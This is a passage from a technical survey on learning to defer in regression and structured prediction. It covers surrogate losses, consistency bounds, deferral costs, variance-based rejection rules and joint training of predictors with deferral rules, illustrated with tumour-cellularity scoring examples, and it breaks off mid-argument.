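# Learning to defer in regression and structured prediction: surrogate losses, costs and consistency

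## Deferral, surrogate losses and consistency

Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, studies systems that can either answer a case or hand it to an expert, which may be a person or a larger model that costs more to run. Such a system learns a predictor $h$, which produces the system's own answer, and a deferral rule $r$. The deferral rule, also called a rejector or a router, decides from the input whether to use that answer or an expert's, and which expert's if there are several. The field grew out of older work on abstention, in which a classifier may decline to answer at a cost that does not depend on the true answer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces that work to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 and treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost.

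Breast cancer pathology is an everyday example. When patients are treated before surgery, pathologists judge the response partly by tumour cellularity, the percentage of the tumour bed's area that tumour cells occupy. They estimate it by eye from stained slides, which is slow and gives results that vary between pathologists (Petrick, Akbar and colleagues, 2021, *SPIE-AAPM-NCI BreastPathQ Challenge*). In the 2018 BreastPathQ contest, 39 teams built models that score a small image patch from 0 to 100%. The organisers estimated how often a model put two random patches in the same order as a pathologist. The 100 submitted models ranged from 0.497, which is no better than guessing, to 0.941. The same measure of agreement between the two pathologists was 0.927.

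A hospital with such a model could let it score the patches it handles well and send the rest to a pathologist. Pathologists can also be wrong, and their scores can differ. In *Automated and Manual Quantification of Tumour Cellularity in Digital Slides*, 18% of one pathologist's test scores were above 70%, compared with 31% of the other's. The deferral rule therefore has to weigh the model's errors against the pathologist's and also account for the pathologist's time.

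### The deferral loss

The same two pathologists also sorted each patch into one of four categories: no tumour cells, low, medium or high. With categories an answer is simply right or wrong, and most of the theory covers this setting. For an input $x$ with true label $y$ and expert's answer $m$, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the deferral loss as

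$$L_{\text{def}}(h,r;x,y,m)=\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $r(x)=1$ means "defer". The loss is the predictor's error when the system answers and the deferral cost when it defers. The deferral cost is the expert's error plus, in some cases, a fixed consultation fee. With several experts, the loss has one deferral cost term for each, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest a cost of the form $c_j(x,y)=\alpha_j\mathbb{1}\{g_j(x)\neq y\}+\beta_j$, where $g_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s answer and $\beta_j$ is the fee.

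If all the probabilities are known, the predictor minimises this loss by giving the most probable label, and the deferral rule does so by deferring when the expert's probability of being right on such an input exceeds that label's probability by at least the fee. Suppose that for some patch the four categories have probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.3, and that the pathologist is right on 70% of patches like it. Answering "medium" then has an expected loss of 0.5 and deferring has an expected loss of 0.3 plus the fee, so the patch should go to the pathologist unless the fee exceeds 0.2. The conditional risk is the loss of a given answer at a given input, averaged over the possible true values, and most proofs in the field work by comparing conditional risks in this way.

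Learning the rule from data is harder. A model's scores change smoothly with its parameters, but the deferral loss jumps when the model's output for some input switches from one label to another, or between a label and deferral, and is flat otherwise. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods, the usual way of training neural networks, cannot minimise it. Minimising it directly is also computationally hard for most classes of model. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother and often convex function that stands in for the target loss during training. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) explains that convexity makes the computation efficient, but that replacing the target loss has statistical consequences. Without a proof linking the two losses, a model that does well on the surrogate may still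 do badly on the target.

### What a surrogate can guarantee

The simplest proofs concern binary classification, with labels $-1$ and $+1$ and a real-valued score $f$ whose sign is the answer. Let $\eta$ be the probability of $+1$ at some input, and let the surrogate be $\phi(yf)$. Its conditional risk is $C_\eta(f)=\eta\,\phi(f)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-f)$. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta\neq\tfrac12$,

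$$\inf_{f:\,f(2\eta-1)\le 0} C_\eta(f)\;>\;\inf_{f} C_\eta(f).$$

A score that is zero or has the wrong sign can never come arbitrarily close to the lowest risk. The best score therefore has the sign of the more probable label, as *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) explains. A convex surrogate is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, a test that *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) takes from Bartlett and colleagues. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$ has slope $-\tfrac12$ at zero and passes. The function $\max(0,-z)$ has a kink at zero and fails, since $f=0$ attains its lowest risk whatever $\eta$ is, and a score of zero favours neither label. Calibration guarantees the right decision at one input when the score can take any value, but it doesn't account for the fact that a real model must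 use the same parameters for all inputs.

Bayes-consistency is the corresponding property for a whole population and for any target loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines a surrogate as Bayes-consistent if every sequence of models whose expected surrogate loss approaches its minimum also yields decisions whose expected target loss approaches its minimum. Both minima are taken over all measurable functions. This is a weakness because nobody trains over all functions, and a statement about limits does not apply to a model that stops some way short of the minimum. Mozannar and Sontag recall that if even the best linear separator makes some errors, the one that a convex surrogate selects can have arbitrarily high error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) also cites experiments by Long and Servedio in 2013, in which some losses that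 are not Bayes-consistent did significantly better than one that is.

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced a guarantee that takes the class of models into account. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class, $\mathcal{E}(h)$ the expected loss of a model $h$, and $\mathcal{E}^*(\mathcal{H})$ the lowest expected loss within the class. In its basic form an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound is an inequality

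$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{target}}(h)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{H})\;\le\;\Gamma\big(\mathcal{E}_{\text{surrogate}}(h)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{surrogate}}(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

that holds for every $h$ in the class, with $\Gamma$ a non-decreasing function. The inequality applies at any point of training, and the shape of $\Gamma$ matters a good deal. For deferral with $n_e$ experts and a logistic surrogate, Mao and colleagues obtain $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt2\,(n_e+1)\sqrt t$. With one expert, a surrogate excess of 0.01 guarantees only that the deferral loss is within 0.28 of the best in the class, which is not much when the loss itself runs from 0 to 1. Bringing the guarantee down to 0.028 takes a surrogate excess of 0.0001. Nor does the bound say that the class contains a good model, because both sides measure distance from the best model available.

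The figures above assume that the class is rich enough to reach the lowest surrogate loss that any function could reach. Without that assumption each side of the inequality gains a term, the minimizability gap of the corresponding loss. For a loss $\ell$ it is

$$\mathcal{M}_\ell(\mathcal{H})=\mathcal{E}^*_\ell(\mathcal{H})-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\,\ell(h,x,y)\Big].$$

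In the left-hand term, a single model has to serve every input, whereas the right-hand term allows a different model from the class at each input. For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of patch, with cellularity 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and each model in the class returns a constant between 0.2 and 0.8. The best single model returns 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.25. Choosing a model separately for each patch would give 0.2 for the first kind and 0.8 for the second, with a loss of 0.04 on both, so the gap is 0.21. The gap never exceeds the approximation error, which is the difference in expected loss between the best model in the class and the best of all functions, here 0.25.

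For the usual losses, the gap is zero when the class contains all functions. For a restricted class it is generally positive, and Zhong describes it as a property of the class and the data that one cannot hope to estimate or minimise. Even if training reduces the surrogate excess to zero, $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\text{surrogate}}(\mathcal{H}))$ remains on the right-hand side. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound for a weak class of models may therefore guarantee very little, and we cannot compute from the data how much it guarantees.

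### An extra class for the expert

Mozannar and Sontag gave the first Bayes-consistent surrogate for deferral with any number of labels, and their construction became the standard one. To the $K$ ordinary labels they add one more, written $\perp$, which stands for the expert. The model produces $K+1$ scores and defers when the score of $\perp$ is the highest. A softmax turns the scores into positive shares $p$ that sum to one, and the surrogate is

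$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

When the expert is wrong, only the first term remains, which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classification. When the expert is right, both the true label and the extra class count as correct.

The consistency proof is short. Let $\eta_i$ be the probability of label $i$ at some input and $a$ the probability that the expert is right there. Averaging the surrogate over the possible labels and expert answers, and setting the derivatives to zero, gives

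$$p_i=\frac{\eta_i}{1+a},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The shares all have the same denominator, so the best action has the largest share. For the patch above, the four labels get shares of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.29 and 0.18, and the extra class gets 0.41, so the system correctly defers.

In practice, the construction needs one more output unit and a changed loss. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who is perfect on some classes and guesses on the others. Their baseline trained a classifier and a model of the expert separately, then compared their confidence to decide whether to defer. The extra-class method beat the baseline by about one percentage point on average, and by more when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, it reached 70.12% accuracy, against 62.33% for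 the baseline.

For several experts, Mao and colleagues derive a general version by rewriting the deferral loss. A deferral is never the correct label, so they first count it as an ordinary misclassification with loss 1 and then correct the amount. With $n$ labels, and experts as labels $n+1,\dots,n+n_e$, the result is

$$L_{\text{def}}=\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}\big(1-c_j(x,y)\big)\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq n+j\}+\text{terms without }h.$$

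Here $h$ picks from the enlarged list, so it is both the predictor and the deferral rule. Every indicator is now an ordinary classification error over that list, and any good surrogate for classification can replace it.

In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) still call this the dominant approach to learning both parts at once, but they find that it trains badly as experts are added. In the cross-entropy version, each correct expert adds another logarithm to the loss. An example that six of eight experts get right therefore counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary classification, and such examples tend to be the easy ones. Consistency does not rule out this problem, because it describes the end result of training, not how training gets there. Their alternative uses one softmax for the labels and a separate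 probability that each expert is right. In their comparisons, it was the only method that stayed stable as experts were added.

### Why a number needs two functions

The extra-class construction needs a finite list of labels, each with its own score. A regressor, a predictor that outputs a number, has no such list. It returns one value, say 62% cellularity, and does not score the other possible values, so there are no scores to compare with the expert's. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) rule out the construction for this reason in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*. The rewriting of the loss also fails because it starts by counting a deferral as a mistake of size exactly 1, and regression errors have no standard size.

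The older confidence-based methods fail for a different reason. They work for classifiers because a low probability for the top label, such as 0.4, indicates uncertainty, so a threshold on that probability makes a workable deferral rule. Mao and colleagues observe that the size of a predicted number does not measure confidence in the same way. A prediction of 80% cellularity is no more certain than a prediction of 20%. Dividing the scale into bins would bring back a list of labels, but a two-point error across the edge of a bin would then be penalized as heavily as a sixty-point error. One could also train a second output to estimate the regressor's error, but that output is already a separate function with its own parameters and training problem.

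Work on regression therefore learns two functions, $h$ for the answer and $r$ for the decision. For each input, $r$ scores the options 0, 1, …, $n_e$. The system uses $h(x)$ if option 0 scores highest and defers to expert $j$ if option $j$ does. The loss has the same form as before, equal to the error of $h(x)$ when the system answers and the expert's error plus a fee when it defers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) states this loss briefly. Squared error is already smooth in $h$, so the only remaining discontinuity is in the choice made by $r$. The loss still couples the two functions, because the error of $h$ counts only on the inputs that $r$ does not defer.

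Separate functions can be the better choice even in classification. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives an example on a disc divided by a straight line. On one side the two labels are equally likely, so the system should abstain; on the other a second line separates the labels perfectly. A linear $h$ and a linear $r$ solve this exactly. With an extra class and linear scores, the system abstains where one linear function exceeds the absolute value of another, and that region cannot match the side where it should abstain. However, Bayes-consistent surrogates for the two-function form were hard to find for more than two labels. Ni and colleagues could not find one in 2019 and left the question open, until *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* supplied several.

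Extending learning to defer from classification to regression and structured prediction leaves three questions. The first is how to set the deferral cost when the regressor and the expert can both be wrong by any amount and the cost must be in the same units as their errors. The second is whether to train the predictor and the deferral rule together (single-stage training) or the predictor first and the deferral rule afterwards (two-stage training). Mozannar and Sontag argue for joint training with an example in which the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A linear classifier trained on everyone may fit neither group, while one trained along with the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller. But Mao and colleagues note in their work on regression that the predictor often exists already and cannot be retrained. The third question is whether a system that produces structured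 outputs should defer the whole output or only the parts it is likely to get wrong. Structured outputs are answers made of several dependent parts, such as a sentence or a labelled box around an object in an image.

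## What deferral costs when errors have a size

In classification a wrong answer costs 1, so a consultation fee of 0.2 is easy to read as a fifth of a mistake. Regression has no such unit. Mao and colleagues define the regression deferral loss for a predictor $h$, a deferral rule $r$ and experts $g_1,\dots,g_{n_e}$ as

$$L_{\text{def}}(h,r,x,y)=L(h(x),y)\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}c_j(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=j\},\qquad c_j(x,y)=L(g_j(x),y)+\alpha_j.$$

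Here $L$ is a regression loss, such as the squared error $(a-y)^2$ or the absolute error $|a-y|$ of an answer $a$, and $\alpha_j$ is expert $j$'s fee. Mao and colleagues require only that the losses and costs have an upper bound. The squared error of a cellularity score meets this condition because it cannot exceed 10,000.

Suppose that, given a patch's appearance, its true cellularity is equally likely to be 60% or 45%. The predictor answers 50%, pathologist A would answer 58% and pathologist B 40%. The loss is the squared error, plus a fee of 10 squared percentage points for deferring to either pathologist. If the truth is 60%, the loss is 100 for the predictor's answer, $2^2+10=14$ for A's and $20^2+10=410$ for B's. If the truth is 45%, the losses are 25, 179 and 35, respectively.

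### What the cost may depend on

The simplest deferral cost is a constant. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assigns the same cost $c$ to every case that goes to a human. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) allows a cost $c(x)$ that depends on the input, although its experiments use constant costs. An input-dependent cost would suit a hospital where large or badly stained slides take longer to read. In both papers the cost does not depend on the true value, so both deal with abstention.

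The cost $c_j(x,y)$ of Mao and colleagues also depends on the true value. They call this crucial for deferral because each cost has to reflect the accuracy of its expert. For the patch above, pathologist A is 2 points off if the truth is 60 and 13 points off if it is 45, so no single number attached to the patch can equal both errors. A cost that depended only on the input could at best equal A's average error on patches of this kind. That would be enough to make the right decision, but somebody would have to know the average beforehand for every kind of patch. With a label-dependent cost, the deferral rule can learn the averages from training data that contain the true value and the expert's answer for each case, because the cost of each case is the difference between the two.

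### Comparing conditional risks

As in classification, the best deferral rule compares conditional risks. The predictor's expected loss is $\mathbb{E}[L(h(x),Y)\mid x]$, and the expected loss of deferring to expert $j$ is $\bar c_j(x)=\mathbb{E}[c_j(x,Y)\mid x]$. If the rule can be any function, it can choose separately at every input, so the best rule picks the option with the smallest of these $n_e+1$ expected losses. For the patch, they are 62.5 for the predictor, 96.5 for A and 222.5 for B, so the predictor should answer.

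This comparison holds for every bounded loss. It also shows that the true value matters little once the averages are known. If the true value had been 60, A would have been by far the best choice, but a rule based only on the patch cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The variance rule

With squared error the comparison takes a simpler form. Let $\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$ be the conditional mean of the true value and $\sigma^2(x)$ its conditional variance. For any answer $a$, write $a-Y=(a-\mu(x))+(\mu(x)-Y)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero because $\mu(x)-Y$ does, which leaves

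$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-Y)^2\mid x\big]=\sigma^2(x)+\big(a-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

The last term is the squared bias of the answer. It vanishes when $a=\mu(x)$, so the conditional mean is the best answer and its risk is the variance. If deferring costs $c(x)$, the optimal system is therefore

$$h^*(x)=\mu(x),\qquad\text{defer where }\sigma^2(x)>c(x).$$

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, proved this for a constant cost, and Cheng and colleagues extended it to costs that depend on the input. For the patch, the conditional mean is 52.5 and the variance is 56.25, so an ideal predictor should defer only if the deferral cost is less than 56.25.

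The rule matches the older one for classifiers. If $y$ can only be 0 or 1, the variance is $\mu(x)(1-\mu(x))$, which is largest when the two labels are equally likely. Denis and colleagues point out that thresholding the variance is then equivalent to thresholding the label's probability.

A real regressor differs from the conditional mean, so its risk includes its squared bias. For a given regressor $h$, Li and colleagues therefore defer where $\sigma^2(x)+(h(x)-\mu(x))^2$ exceeds $c$. With the predictor that answers 50, the threshold for the patch rises from 56.25 to 62.5. Li and colleagues stress that no regressor can reduce the variance, which comes from the data, whereas a better regressor could remove the bias. The deferral rule depends only on the sum, so it treats noisy cases and badly fitted ones the same way.

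### When an expert can beat the conditional mean

The variance rule takes the cost of deferring as given. When that cost includes an expert's error, the same decomposition applies to the expert. Suppose the expert sees exactly what the model sees, so that the expert's answer is some function $g(x)$. Its conditional risk is

$$\sigma^2(x)+\big(g(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2\;\ge\;\sigma^2(x).$$

Such an expert never beats the conditional mean, even without a fee. Excluding their fees, the two pathologists above have risks of 86.5 and 212.5, compared with a variance of 56.25. Random variation in the expert's answers only adds to the second term. Deferral can therefore help only if the predictor is less accurate than the conditional mean or the expert knows something about the case that $x$ does not contain.

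Take first a predictor that falls short. The variance appears in both risks and cancels, so the system should defer where

$$\big(h(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2>\big(g(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2+\alpha.$$

When the expert and the model work from the same inputs, the noise in a case doesn't affect whether to defer, whereas in abstention high variance is reason enough to decline. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, the predictors are linear models and the experts are neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers that use the same inputs. On Airfoil, a dataset of noise measurements from wing sections, the linear model alone had a mean squared error of 23.35. Allowing deferral to the three networks, with no fee, reduced the error to 8.81. Since the networks had no extra information, the improvement comes from patterns that a linear model cannot fit. It is weak evidence of what a human expert would add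 to a good model.

For an expert who knows more than $x$, let $M$ be the expert's answer, which can now vary between cases with the same $x$. The same algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-Y)^2\mid x\big]=\sigma^2(x)+\mathbb{E}\big[(M-\mu(x))^2\mid x\big]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(M,Y\mid x).$$

The covariance measures how far the expert's departures from the conditional mean follow the truth. Deferring can lower the risk only if twice the covariance exceeds the mean squared departure, and an expert who is usually right can fail this test. For example, among patches that the model cannot tell apart, half might have a true cellularity of 30% and half 50%. The conditional mean is 40 and the variance is 100, so answering 40 is always off by 10 and has a risk of 100. A pathologist who can also see the surrounding tissue answers either 30 or 50. If the pathologist is right 80% of the time, the conditional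 risk is $0.2\times20^2=80$, and deferring is better for any fee below 20. If the pathologist is right 70% of the time, the risk is 120, and the system should keep answering 40.

Experts with extra information seem to be common. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) argue that experts often draw on information that an algorithm's training data do not encode. They find that algorithms often outperform people on average, but that human judgment can still improve predictions for particular cases, which can be identified in advance. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers a statistical test of whether a forecaster shows expertise that no algorithm could replicate, and applies it to emergency physicians who assess patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The paper treats passing the test as a necessary condition for people and algorithms to complement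 each other. Passing is not sufficient under the deferral loss, because the pathologist who is right 70% of the time adds information but still has a higher expected loss than the conditional mean. The system could use that information if it were allowed to adjust the expert's answer, as it is in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* by Montreuil and colleagues, where the error is measured on the adjusted answer.

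### Loss and fee have to match

So far the loss has been the squared error, but a different loss can change whether the system should defer. Suppose four equally common cases look the same to the system. The predictor's error is 2 on every case, the expert's errors are 0, 0, 0 and 5, and there is no fee for deferring. Under squared error, the predictor's risk is 4 and the expert's is $25/4=6.25$, so the system should answer. Under absolute error, the risks are 2 and 1.25, so it should defer. For the general loss $|a-y|^p$, which Mao and colleagues also cover, the system should defer when $p$ is below about 1.5 and answer when it is above.

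Either decision can be right, depending on the task. Squared error suits tasks in which one large error does more harm than several small ones, while absolute error suits tasks in which harm grows in proportion to the error. Under absolute error, the case would go to the pathologist who is right 70% of the time and otherwise 20 points off, because the pathologist's expected error is 6, compared with 10 for a constant answer of 40.

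The loss also changes which cases count as uncertain. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the conditional median, and the remaining risk is the average distance from it. For example, suppose the truth at one input is 2 above or 2 below the prediction, equally often. At a second input, the prediction is exact nine times in ten and otherwise 10 too high or 10 too low, equally often. The first input has the lower variance (4 versus 10) but the larger average distance (2 versus 1). With a constant deferral cost of 5 under squared error, the system defers only on the second input. With a cost of 1.5 under absolute error, it defers only on the first.

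The fee must also be in the units of the loss. Suppose a model that estimates the lengths of rooms in metres has a conditional risk of 4 square metres, the expert's is 1, and the fee is 5. The expected loss from deferring, including the fee, is 6, so the system should answer. If the same lengths are recorded in centimetres and the fee stays at 5, the risks become 40,000 and 10,000 square centimetres. Deferring now gives a total of 10,005, so the system should defer, even though the model, the expert and the price of consulting haven't changed. To keep the original decision, the fee would have to grow by the same factor as the loss, to 50,000. The same problem arises when a programmer rescales the target before training, for instance by dividing it by its standard deviation, and forgets to rescale the fee.

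Published experiments differ in whether they scale the deferral cost to each dataset's errors. Mao and colleagues use the same three costs, 4, 8 and 12, on three datasets with different targets. The lowest cost equals 17% of the linear model's mean squared error on Airfoil, but only 3% on Concrete, a dataset of concrete strengths where that error is 120.20. Relative to the model's error, the same cost is therefore about five times as large on Airfoil as on Concrete. Cheng and colleagues instead set the costs for each dataset by reference to the error of an ordinary regressor. Their costs run from 0.005 to 0.025 on the BreastPathQ patches, which are scored from 0 to 1, and from 60 to 120 on a set of face photographs labelled with age.

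The square roots of these costs are easier to interpret. With a constant cost $c$, the system defers where its root-mean-square error would exceed $\sqrt c$, so the costs for the patches correspond to errors of about 7 and 16 percentage points, and those for the photographs to errors of about 8 and 11 years. These thresholds are plausible, but they are based on what the regressor can achieve, not on the value of a pathologist's time. A hospital would still have to decide how large an error it would accept to save one reading, and neither paper offers a method for deciding this.

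### Fixing the deferral rate instead

Selective regression avoids setting a deferral cost by limiting the share of cases that the system may defer. Denis and colleagues minimise the mean squared error on the cases that the system answers, provided that it defers at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all cases. They prefer this approach because a deferral cost is hard to interpret and controls neither the error nor the deferral rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, raise the related problem that prediction errors and deferrals may have different physical units. Cheng and colleagues hold instead that in many applications a cost is easier to provide than a rate.

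Whether it is easier to set a cost per deferral or a limit on the number of deferrals depends on what restricts the use of experts. A laboratory with two pathologists knows how many patches they can read in a week, but probably not what a reading is worth in squared percentage points. A firm that pays for each call to a larger model knows the price, but still has to convert it into units of error. Cheng and colleagues' own results support the complaint that setting a cost gives poor control over how often the system defers. At a cost of 120 on the face photographs, their system deferred 37% of the cases on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over five runs, which is too much variation to plan the experts' weekly work.

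The two problems nevertheless have the same solution. Suppose each deferral has a constant cost $c$. Rules that defer the same share of cases then have the same deferral cost, so the rule with the lowest sum of error and deferral cost also has the lowest error on the cases it answers. The variance rule minimizes this sum, so no other rule that defers as often has a lower error. Setting $c$ to the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of $\sigma^2(X)$ makes the variance rule defer exactly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Deferring less often would not help, because the system would then have to answer harder cases as well.

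Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patch, with conditional variances of 10, 40, 90, 160 and 250. At a deferral cost of 100, or a deferral rate of 40%, an ideal system defers the last two kinds, and the mean squared error on the remaining patches is 46.7. At a rate of 20%, or any cost between 160 and 250, it defers only the last kind, and the error is 75. At a rate of 30%, it should defer all the patches with variance 250 and a random half of those with variance 160, which gives an error of 62.9.

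Denis and colleagues avoid such ties by assuming that the variance has a continuous distribution. Franc and colleagues handle them fully for any loss, but only for a finite set of labels. They show that a fixed cost, a fixed rate and a ceiling on the average error all lead to a threshold on the conditional risk, with a random choice at the threshold. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting*, prove the corresponding result for numerical forecasts over several time steps when the system must give or withhold the whole forecast. The system should add up the conditional risks of the steps and apply the threshold to the sum. For squared error, they equate the conditional risk with the conditional variance, but the two are equal only if the forecaster predicts the conditional mean.

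The threshold is easy to set from data because it depends only on the inputs. Denis and colleagues estimate the mean and the variance from labelled cases, then compute the quantile on a second, unlabelled sample. With $N$ unlabelled cases, the deferral rate differs from its target by order $1/\sqrt N$. Li and colleagues give a version for any regressor and any score used as a proxy for its risk. To defer at most 30% of cases, one can compute the score on 99 fresh inputs and use the 70th smallest value as the threshold. The chance that the system answers a new case is then at least 70%, however poor the score is.

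With a poor score, a model still defers the wrong cases. In experiments by Denis and colleagues, deferring half of the Airfoil cases halved a random forest's error. On a dataset of chemicals toxic to fish, however, a support vector machine's error did not fall steadily as it deferred more cases. They suspected a bad variance estimate, and the error did fall steadily when they used a random forest to estimate the variance instead.

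Cheng and colleagues compared their cost-based training with two methods that target a deferral rate: an adaptation of Denis and colleagues' procedure, and SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to meet a given rate. They matched the rates as closely as they could. Their method had the lowest error on answered cases in 14 of 17 comparisons, but nearly all the margins were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Mao and colleagues cite this comparison as a sign that selective methods perform worse. Margins this small only weakly support that claim, and they fit the theory at least as well, since all three methods aim at the same rule.

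Ranking inputs by variance is right only for squared error. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) gives a recent example with models that output a range instead of a single number. For a fixed predictor, a learned abstention rule beat the natural rule of abstaining where the range is widest. It did so on every dataset, under a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, because the wide ranges were not the ones that missed. The learned rule picks out inputs that are hard for the model, but the paper notes that in some applications what matters instead is whether acting on the prediction is expected to lead to a loss.

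Deferring the hardest inputs is also a mistake when the expert is fallible. Selective regression counts only the errors on cases the system keeps, and Mao and colleagues exclude it from their setting because it cannot handle several experts or costs that depend on the true value. Suppose the system can defer only one of two patches. On the first, the predictor's risk is 250 and the pathologist's is 240. On the second, the risks are 160 and 20. Ranking by variance defers the first patch and reduces the total loss by 10, while deferring the second would reduce it by 140. When deferrals are limited, the system should rank cases by the predictor's conditional risk minus the expert's. This is the same as ranking by variance only if the predictor gives the conditional mean and the expert's risk is the same for every case.

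## Training the regressor and the deferral rule together

The rules above determine which cases a given predictor should defer. The argument for single-stage training is that the predictor only has to answer the cases that aren't deferred, so a model too simple to fit every case should be trained mainly to fit those.

Suppose a linear regressor estimates cellularity from one feature, the density of dark nuclei. Four patches have densities 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true cellularities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 65%. Deferring a patch adds 20 squared percentage points to the loss. The least-squares line through all four predicts 14, 28, 42 and 56, with squared errors of 36, 9, 144 and 81. If the system keeps this line and can defer only one patch, it will defer the third, which has the largest error, for a total loss of 36 + 9 + 81 + 20 = 146. But the first three patches lie exactly on a line, and the third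 has the largest error only because the fourth pulls the fitted line up. Deferring the fourth and fitting the line to the other three reduces the total loss to 20.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove a general version of this argument. They start with the model that is best when it answers every case, and the best deferral rule for that model under a limit on deferrals. If the average gradient of the model's loss over the deferred cases is not zero, some other model does better once the system can defer. At the best model for all cases, the gradients sum to zero over all cases. So if they don't sum to zero over the deferred cases, they don't over the kept cases either, and a small change in the parameters lowers the loss on the cases that the model will answer. In the example, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the height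 of the line is 24 on the deferred third patch and −24 on the three kept patches together, so raising the line slightly lowers the error on the kept patches.

By the same condition, joint training cannot improve a regressor that returns the conditional mean under squared error, because its average gradient is zero at every input, whichever inputs the system defers. The argument for joint training therefore applies only to regressors that do not match the conditional mean, for instance because they have few parameters or a heavy penalty on large weights.

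### Choosing training cases for people

De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, choose the deferred training cases directly. Their regressor is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. For $N$ training cases with inputs $x_i$, true values $y_i$ and known human errors $c_i$, they look for weights $w$ and a set $S$ of at most $n$ cases for people that minimise

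$$J(w,S)=\sum_{i\in S}c_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\Big[(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2\Big].$$

For any given $S$, the best $w$ is the usual ridge solution on the remaining cases, so the only difficulty is choosing $S$. There are about $10^{55}$ ways to pick 40 cases out of 400.

De and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. They consider the special case in which people make no errors, there is no penalty, and the true values follow a linear rule exactly, except in at most $n$ corrupted cases. Handing a case to a person then adds no error and removes the case from the fit, so the task is to find the $N-n$ cases that a linear model fits best. This is robust least-squares regression, which was already known to be NP-hard. The four patches are a small instance of this problem, with the fourth as the corrupted case.

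De and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm. It starts with every case assigned to the regressor. At each step it tries deferring each remaining case, refits the regressor on the others, and defers the case that lowers the loss the most. It stops after deferring $n$ cases. On the four patches, with a negligible penalty, the algorithm defers the fourth because it compares losses after refitting, which are 20 for deferring the fourth patch and 84 for deferring the third. The refitting takes a lot of computation, and for a given $n$ the running time grows with the square of the number of training cases.

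The algorithm's guarantee depends on a form of diminishing returns. A function of sets is submodular if adding an item to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set containing that small set. De and colleagues show that $-\log J$ is approximately submodular, meaning that the gain from handing over a case early is at least $1-\alpha$ times the gain from handing it over later, for some $\alpha<1$. They assume that each human error $c_i$ is less than $\gamma y_i^2$ for some $\gamma<1$, and that $\lambda$ exceeds $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest squared length of an input vector. If people can be off by up to half the true value, $\gamma$ is 1/4 and $\lambda$ has to be more than a third of that squared length, which is a heavy penalty.

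For functions of this kind, Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez (2018), in *Non-submodular Function Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint, with Applications*, proved that a greedy algorithm achieves at least a fraction $1/(1+\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha})$ of the best possible value. De and colleagues state the result for $-\log J$ itself. Under their assumptions that quantity is negative, and a fraction of a negative optimum would be better than the optimum. The proof needs a function that is zero before anything goes to people, so the guarantee has to apply to the reduction in $\log J$:

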